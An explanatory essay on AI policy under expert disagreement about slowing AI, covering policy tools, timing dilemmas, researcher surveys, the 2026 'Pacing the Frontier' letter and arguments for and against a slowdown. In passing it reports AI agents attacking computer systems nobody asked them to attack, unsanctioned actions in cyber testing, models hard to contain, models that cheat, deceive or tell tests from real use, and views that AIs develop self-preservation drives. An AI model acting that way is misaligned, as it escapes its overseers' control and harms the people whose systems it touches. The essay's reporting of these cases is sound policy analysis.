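# Can policymakers reliably make AI policy that does more good than harm while experts disagree about slowing AI?

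## What would it take for an AI policy to do more good than harm?

AI policy covers the laws, orders, standards and spending through which governments influence how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Much of the argument in 2026 is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Some people want governments to bring about a slowdown, in which AI capabilities keep advancing but more slowly than they otherwise would. Some go further and want a pause, which is a temporary or conditional halt to developing AI above a stated level of capability. Others expect either step to do damage, and AI researchers surveyed about the pace of progress are divided. Officials have to make decisions while this dispute is unresolved, so they need a way to judge whether a policy does more good than harm.

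### Who makes AI policy, and with what tools

Legislatures write the most durable rules. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the European Union's AI Act, which applies across the member states, as the first attempt at a comprehensive approach. In the United States, Congress has made little use of its power over frontier AI, and more policy comes from executive orders and from agencies that apply older statutes to new cases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of the most capable American models with export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. States, most visibly California, and some cities also legislate. New York City, for example, regulates the software that employers use to screen job applicants.

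Policy tools differ in how they affect the speed of AI progress. A pause or a legal speed limit is meant to slow it. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has called for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the frontier company Anthropic, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposes legislation to pace the frontier and set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors.

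Other tools slow AI only as a side effect. Amodei's outline also includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with much the same access as a company's own staff. A testing rule is meant to catch dangerous models, but a company that must finish its tests before releasing a model will often release it later. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that could slow it, especially if rivals adopt none. Export controls are harder to classify because they usually aim to slow AI abroad but not at home.

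Other rules hardly affect the pace of AI development. The AI Act bans social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, with exceptions for medicine and safety, software that infers people's emotions at work or school. It also requires systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or border control to pass an assessment before they go on sale. Such rules limit what people may do with AI but mostly don't restrict the training of the next frontier model. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and spending on sturdier infrastructure also have little effect on training. A use rule strict enough to shrink the market for AI would eventually slow development, so this grouping reflects only each policy's main effect. Still, it narrows the problem, because the dispute over pace bears directly on a pause, less on a testing rule and barely at all on a ban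 on social scoring.

### Good, harm and the baseline

A policy does more good than harm if it leaves the world better off than the baseline, which is what would have happened without the policy. Everything the policy changes counts, including its unintended effects, which are the good or bad results that policymakers did not aim for.

Whether a law does more good than harm depends on what would have happened without it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that last year criminals used AI to attack hospitals, and 100 patients died. Parliament then made companies test every frontier model for three months before release. This year 140 patients die in such attacks, and another 30 die because the tests delayed a diagnostic model that would have saved them. Comparing this year with last year makes the law look harmful, because it ignores how much the models improved in between. If criminals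 using untested models would have killed 200 patients this year, the law prevented 60 deaths and caused 30, so it did more good than harm. But if last year's attacks would have frightened the companies into running the same tests without a law, all 170 deaths would have happened anyway, and the law had no effect.

Nobody observes the 200, so someone has to estimate it. That requires a view of where AI was heading, which is one of the things experts disagree about. Some AI companies already reason this way when they judge a new model by its "marginal risk", which Bengio and colleagues explain as the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The choice of baseline matters there too, because if every company compares its model with its rivals' latest, each can find only a small added risk while the total risk grows.

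Weighing a policy's good against its harm also requires judging whose gains and losses matter. Fry argues that official risk categories contain unstated judgements of this kind, and that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm. If Fry is right, an honest assessment of some policies would give a range of scores rather than a single one.

Policymakers reliably make good AI policy only if most of the policies they make over a long period do more good than harm, so one success or failure cannot settle the question. A single result may also reflect good or bad luck rather than how careful the policy was. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies have managed dangerous technologies, gives an example. In the early 1970s biologists halted work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms,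 because some experts feared that a modified organism could spread catastrophically. The biologists resumed after assessing the danger and tightening laboratory safety, and no catastrophe followed. The article leaves open whether they managed the risk well or were lucky. When a disaster is rare, even a few decades without one may not be long enough to show whether a policy works.

Counting successful policies can also mislead, because a government could get nine out of ten right and still do more harm than good if the tenth did enough damage.

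### Acting early and acting late

Two dilemmas about timing come up constantly in this debate and are easy to confuse. One is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that while a technology is young and society could still control it, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and by the time these are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, restates this as a formal argument in which a technology is always at either the early stage or the late one, and each has its own bad result.

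A technology becomes harder to control as investors and workers gain an interest in keeping it and habits and infrastructure form around it. Carmakers had put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators began to clean them up. Collingridge still thought control was possible, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also stresses. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. He also expected experts to disagree, and wanted a way of making decisions that allowed for it.

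The dilemma has been worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators did well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a pollutant with known chemistry. They had more trouble where the mechanism was new or the technology was hard to define. The article counts AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology as hard to define, so a rule on any of them can easily cover too much or too little.

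The evidence dilemma comes from the international safety reports, and its wording has changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early risks "ineffective or even harmful interventions", while waiting leaves society "vulnerable". Their summary adds that ineffective interventions can become entrenched. In the 2025 version, a hasty rule could at worst waste effort, but in the 2026 version it can leave people worse off than no rule.

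Under Collingridge's dilemma, policymakers who wait learn what to do only once the technology is too entrenched to control. The evidence dilemma is different because the harm may arrive before the proof, even if a government could switch the technology off tomorrow. Suppose a model runs only on one company's servers, and a court could shut it down in an hour. Collingridge's dilemma barely applies because the model isn't entrenched, but the model could still help someone start an epidemic before anybody had evidence that it was able to. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can run them, raise both problems because nobody can recall them after release.

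Keeping technologies and decisions correctable helps against entrenchment, and getting evidence sooner helps with the evidence dilemma. For the latter, the 2025 report pointed to early-warning systems, safeguards that take effect automatically when new evidence of danger appears, and rules requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

Slow institutions make both dilemmas worse. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that legal scholars call this the "pacing problem", which is unrelated to pacing AI in Amodei's sense. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

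*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harms of delay often multiply while those of early intervention often just add up, so delay can be orders of magnitude more harmful. The paper's example of early intervention is requiring extra guardrails after testers find faults in a model. The argument is persuasive for a measure of that size, but less so for a pause. The harms of a pause could also multiply, since each generation of AI may help researchers make the next discoveries, including medical ones.

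### Where the errors come from

Even a government that means well can go wrong for three separate reasons, and curing one of them does little for the others.

One difficulty is not knowing what AI will do. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a model, and that tests before release miss a good deal. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard benchmarks. Models now also distinguish tests from real use more often, so more testing does not necessarily tell us more.

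Experts can also agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about the remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) supports a slowdown now but argues that one made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. The people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause thought one was already justified. Better measurements of AI would not by themselves settle such a dispute, because it depends on what researchers would have done with the extra time.

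Officials can also have the facts and a sensible remedy but draft or enforce it badly. Legislators who tried to ban cloning drew boundaries that scientists soon avoided through small advances in technique. Compute thresholds, which are legal triggers based on how much computation is used to train a model, may fail in the same way. Developers now gain capability by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

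### Inaction

By the definition above, a government that does nothing scores exactly zero, since the world without a policy is the baseline, but courts and companies still act in that world. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that where governments have written no clear rules, oversight tends to fall to the courts, which apply tort, criminal and contract law to cases that nobody had in mind. It cites the prosecution of Robert Morris, the student whose self-copying program clogged the early internet in 1988. Karpf, a critic of the AI companies, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that leaving a handful of them to race for market share and investors' money invites the worst results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that putting off rules for lack of evidence can damage a government's ability to act later, and favours starting with rules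 on process, which bring more information to light.

Inaction may still be right. It avoids delaying whatever benefits AI would bring, and Amodei, who wants a slowdown, illustrates the harm delay can do with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Inaction also avoids leaving later governments with a bad rule they cannot remove. But an official who holds back for these reasons has made a choice, and should be as accountable for its results as someone who writes a law.

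The question became pressing in 2026 because people who build frontier AI began asking for limits on it. In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). On 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei's two reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. Amodei is not a neutral witness, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Others in the industry disagreed about slowing down, as ABC News'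 *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's resistance among the obstacles. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

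## How divided are experts on slowing AI progress?

Most of the evidence on how AI researchers divide over the pace of progress comes from two surveys that are now more than two years old. AI Impacts, a research organisation, asked about pace most directly. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. It asked some of them which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

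About 675 people answered, since AI Impacts kept the survey short by giving most questions to a random part of the sample. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the results:

| Preferred pace | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

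Slightly more people wanted faster progress (38%) than slower (35%), but with this many answers, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Four in five chose the current speed or one step either side of it. Three times as many wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress. Campaigners for and against a slowdown can both cite these figures truthfully, since 62% wanted AI to go no faster than it was going and 65% wanted it to go no slower.

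These answers date from autumn 2023, the year OpenAI launched GPT-4, so "current speed" meant the speed of AI progress then. The same respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Someone who was content with the pace of 2023 might find the pace of 2026 alarming, or might have decided that the earlier worries were overblown. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they do not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

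### Why the answers are not votes on a law

AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that all projects change speed equally. This assumption matters because it removes a common objection to slowing down, that whoever does it gets overtaken. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described American AI companies facing this problem in July 2026. Many of their leading figures thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no company could slow down alone without falling behind. Under AI Impacts' assumption, a slowdown would delay progress but wouldn't give a rival company or China the lead.

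Real laws rarely work like that. A researcher who chose "somewhat slower" could consistently oppose a bill that would slow only American companies, because she may think that less careful developers abroad would catch up and build the same dangerous models. She might support a treaty that bound everyone. A colleague who chose "somewhat faster" could support compulsory safety tests if he thinks one serious accident would delay the field more than the tests would.

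The question also left out how progress would slow. A slowdown might come from a tax on computing power, a licensing agency, an agreement between companies or an economic slump, and each would do good and harm apart from its effect on speed. So an official cannot treat the 35% as supporters of any particular slowdown policy or the 38% as its opponents.

The answers are still useful because they separate the dispute over whether AI progress should slow from the dispute over whether governments could slow it. If nearly everyone had wanted faster progress even with the problem of rivals removed, a slowdown would have had little expert support under any design. If nearly everyone had wanted slower progress, only the practical obstacles would have remained. Neither happened, so researchers in 2023 disagreed about both questions.

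### A second survey

A team at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team gathered 43,325 papers from the AI sections of an online repository, found 165,226 authors and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey covered a broader group than AI Impacts had, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, as well as people who build models. The team analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China.

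The UCL team asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), which leaves about three in ten who took neither side. Disagreeing is a weaker position than wanting a slowdown, because someone who liked the pace of 2024, or who wanted quick progress but not above all else, would also disagree.

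About half of the survey's respondents (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, was inevitable. They were more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though only 5% of them did, compared with 1% of the others.

About 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw a rough balance and 9% saw more risks. When the team asked for their single biggest worry, 3,718 people wrote an answer. Only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. More answers concerned malicious use (11%), careless or mistaken use (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%).

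O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to a public debate dominated by extreme threats, but it is easy to read too much into the figure. Ananya Karanam, the team member who did most of the coding, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it leaves out related concerns. Slightly more respondents (4%) worried about aligning or controlling AI, and a few more wrote about superintelligence or about people losing the power to make decisions. Even with no overlap, these groups would total no more than about 12%.

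More importantly, the question let each respondent name only one worry. In the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Someone can believe that and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The two findings are compatible, although people on either side of the debate often quote one as if it refuted the other.

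### The argument about method

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL argue that the AI Impacts survey's framing undermines the value of its findings, because it treats AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and asks them to put a probability on human extinction. They think scientists with no real basis for a number will give one anyway, and that the average then hides how uncertain and varied the field is. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, outside critics raised concerns about the survey's framing and funding links.

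Grace's reply in the AI Impacts FAQ deals mainly with response bias, the possibility that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. AI Impacts offered payment and sent reminders to draw in people with no special interest in the subject, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit at the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also found that those who had thought about this little or not at all gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as respondents overall.

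That last check is strong evidence that very worried respondents did not push the median up, since removing them should have lowered it. But the check concerns extinction, and AI Impacts has not published the same one for the question about pace.

Grace concedes more about framing. AI Impacts asks many of its questions in several ways because the wording changes the answers, sometimes enormously. In its 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For machines being able to do every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Grace calls such forecasts inconsistent and unreliable, but she defends collecting them. She argues that any decision to rush or regulate a technology already rests on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are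 often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

She also criticises the UCL survey, noting that the team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and reported no effort to measure response bias. She puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own. That comparison is a little unfair because the two figures count different things. The 15% for AI Impacts includes everyone who entered any response, while 4% is roughly the share of invited researchers whose answers the UCL team analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6% for the UCL survey, which counts everyone who started it. Counting only people who finished, the rate was about 14% for AI Impacts and about 5% for UCL. Grace's survey still had a much higher rate, but the great majority of researchers invited to each survey did not respond.

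This dispute matters less to the question of pace than its tone suggests. Most of the criticism of AI Impacts concerns forecasts rather than preferences about speed, although respondents need some view of the future to choose a speed. Two teams used different samples and wordings and have a low opinion of each other's methods, yet neither found a majority for speeding up or for slowing down.

Neither survey measured opinion well inside the frontier companies, whose staff are a small part of the research world. They may think differently from academics. In 25 interviews conducted in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found academics more sceptical that AI progress could become explosive.

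### Researchers and the public

The public is warier of AI than researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, in which 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, three times the share among researchers. In the same survey, 36% did not believe AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, although those based in Britain answered much like the rest.

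Many researchers attribute this gap to people misunderstanding AI research. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of respondents said such misunderstanding explained people's concerns about future risks from AI to a large extent or almost entirely. The UCL team's fuller report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), also found that researchers tend towards a "deficit model" of the public, in which people worry because they lack knowledge. But the report's data fit that model badly. Researchers given a list of possible harms picked the same top three as the public had: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The two groups differed mostly over how much good AI would do.

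Researchers and the public are closer on regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study comparing the views of the American public with those of 1,013 AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about the technology, but both groups wanted more regulation. In Britain, King's College London found that 66% of the public backed close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development and innovation.

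The British poll is better evidence about pace than most polls on AI rules because its question presented slower progress as a side effect of regulation. But it did not ask whether respondents wanted a pause, and people who accept delay as a result of good rules may not want delay for its own sake. "Close regulation" could also mean anything from routine audits to a licence for every new model. The difference between the 66% in that poll and the 35% of researchers who wanted slower progress in the AI Impacts survey does not measure a gap between public and expert opinion, because AI Impacts asked about slower progress without tying it to regulation.

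### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies appealed to the US government in a short letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

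The signers did not ask anyone to use them yet. The statement gives no date or speed for a slowdown, and no test for when one should begin. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

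The signers' comments show how much they disagreed despite endorsing the same text. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that someone should have a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. These three would probably not all have given the same answer to AI Impacts' 2023 question.

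In thezvi's view, the wording was chosen deliberately so that people could sign without sharing any particular view of the danger. Some people who think the danger is extreme disliked the resulting statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called it decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had already published a bolder call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for doing so. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that this call drew more than 50,000 signatures, including those of Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right.

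*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, lists 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 within a day and later reached 1,324, according to Willison's weblog. One observer used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

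Those percentages show how many employees signed the statement, not how many agreed with it. An employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement, feared for her job, or thought it too weak, so the 90% of Anthropic staff who had not signed can't all be counted as opponents. Signing was also easier in some places than in others. Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, which may have encouraged some people to sign and put pressure on others. Almost a quarter of the early signers stayed anonymous. Not all the signers were researchers; they included a recruiter and a sales executive as well as several chief scientists.

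Non-response is a problem for surveys too, and 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not reply. But AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach from a defined group, hid the topic and checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents. Petition organisers, by contrast, want as many names as possible, especially prominent ones.

More than 1,200 people inside these companies, including some who direct the research, supported preparing for a slowdown. Outsiders are therefore not the only ones who worry about the pace of AI progress. But the list establishes only a minimum level of support, and officials cannot tell from it how many of these people's colleagues agree.

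### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

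The concern had been building for months. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who said thinking in the companies began to change with the Hugging Face incident. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing. These events gave staff a concrete reason to change their minds after 2023, which makes reports that they did so more believable than rumours of a general mood would be.

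"Many employees" is vague, however, and people who talk to reporters are rarely typical of their workplace. Fortune (2026) quoted Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But AI Impacts' 2023 survey found that seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was. Marks may be right about frontier companies in 2026, since he was describing different people at a different time, but nobody has yet published a survey that would settle it.

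People can also doubt that a model should be released without wanting to slow AI down. Axios reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so would spare the public some risks, but it could still use the models to build their successors, and progress might even speed up without the public seeing it. Anthropic itself responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

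### Where experts agree

Researchers agree much more widely that society should give AI safety research higher priority. AI Impacts defined this research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving what they can do. The share who wanted it prioritized more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, according to the journal version of the survey paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

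Researchers agree less when they have to rank safety against other work. About 54% said that one well-known description of the alignment problem, that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", points to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

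The experts surveyed also share several concerns about present-day AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and in the UCL survey, 77% picked misinformation as a likely harm. Two-thirds of the UCL respondents said the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, and only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% of the 475 members who answered prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing artificial general intelligence directly.

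Few of these positions depend on how fast someone wants AI to progress. In 2023, 35% of researchers wanted slower progress and 70% wanted more safety research, so about half or more of those who wanted more safety research were content with the current pace or wanted a faster one.

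## Why do experts disagree about slowing AI?

Two researchers can both want more safety research and still disagree about slowing AI, because they may differ over facts, values or the harm slowing would do. The factual questions include how capable AI will become, how soon, and how likely people are to lose control of it. The researchers' values affect how they weigh patients whom a new medicine would save this decade against a small chance of a disaster that kills everyone. The harm from slowing would depend on who complied and what happened when the slowdown ended.

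Experts can disagree about slowing AI without any of them reasoning badly, because they differ about the risk, what a delay would achieve and whose lives to count. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that AI will save ten million lives a year through better medicine, so a one-year delay would lead to ten million more deaths. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The delay would then save more lives than it loses, on average, if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800. A researcher who thinks a year of extra alignment work would cut the risk by one in 100 will want the delay. A colleague who thinks the risk is negligible, or that a careless rival would use the year to finish first, will not. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller cut in risk.

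### Tools and agents

Experts who disagree about one factual question tend to disagree about others too. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. They rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, which were drawn from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. They then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

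Survey respondents who agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. On the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The two views go with different preferences about whether and when to build artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale for the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

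Respondents who knew less about safety research worried less. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means that AIs with very different aims would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of other respondents. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with its premises.

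The survey gives that explanation only weak support. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the concern may come before the knowledge. Safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work, made up about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most, and in a sample this small they could account for a good part of the correlation. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

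Field's reading experiment tested the explanation more directly by assigning passages at random. One was a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and another was a news story that did not discuss catastrophe. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to rule out chance, and very different passages had similar effects. However, the reading took only a few minutes, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. With a response rate of about 10%, the survey may also have attracted people already interested in safety.

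The two camps also overlap. About 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

### Arguments for slowing

The best-known argument concerns alignment:

1. Developers cannot yet align frontier models reliably.
2. The models' capabilities are improving faster than alignment research.
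3. Researchers would use extra time to catch up.

If all three are true, a slowdown lowers the risk of catastrophe. Many people in the industry now accept the first two. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

The third premise was the weak point in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Amodei still thinks the models of that time were too weak to learn much from. But he believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, because current models are capable enough to cheat and deceive, and researchers can learn from watching them do it. The best reply is similar to his objection about the 2023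 models. The most dangerous systems do not exist yet, and a slowdown would postpone the models most like them. That reply is weaker than it was in 2023, but it will become stronger again if researchers run out of things to learn from the models they have.

Another argument is that lawmakers and treaty negotiators cannot keep up with frontier AI and decisions this large need public consent, so AI should slow down enough for the public to have a say. But governments may waste the time. They did a good deal in the eight months after the 2023 letter, even though the companies ignored it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that President Biden ordered developers to share safety-test results, 28 countries signed a declaration on frontier risks at Bletchley Park, and Britain founded an AI Safety Institute. Alarm, rather than spare time, seems to have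 prompted these actions, so a slowdown that reassured people might remove the pressure to act.

The argument that society needs time to adjust applies even if AI never escapes human control. New capabilities help attackers and displace some workers, and both repairing software and retraining people take time. If capabilities arrive more slowly, society spends less time exposed to each one. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. But defenders need good AI too. In his November essay, Amodei writes that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious ones. A slowdown that held back attackers and defenders equally might therefore gain little.

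### Arguments against slowing

The plainest objection to a slowdown is that if AI will cure diseases, delaying the cures means people will die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, in which case each year of delay would mean many more deaths. Supporters of a slowdown reply that extinction or a permanent loss of control would forfeit these benefits altogether, which is worse than getting them late. They can add that doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a slowdown. Nobody knows how many of the cures need a better model than today's, so it is unclear how much that would help.

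The objection that politicians raise most often is about rivals:

1. A slowdown binds only the countries and companies that accept it.
2. The others will carry on and catch up.
3. They will build AI less carefully or use it for worse ends.

Critics argue that a slowdown makes it more likely that the wrong people will build dangerous AI. After the Future of Life Institute called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

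The strongest reply disputes the second premise. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow". China is far behind in making chips and expects to need about ten years to catch up. Until then, it aims to stay only one or two years behind in AI, using smuggled chips and copied advances. If so, a modest American slowdown would shrink the American lead without ending it, and China would have less to copy in the meantime. But the lead may be smaller than the gap in chips suggests. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that some Chinese models were as capable as American ones by some measures. The objection about China also doesn't apply to a slowdown that binds everyone, which is why it matters so much whether such an agreement is possible.

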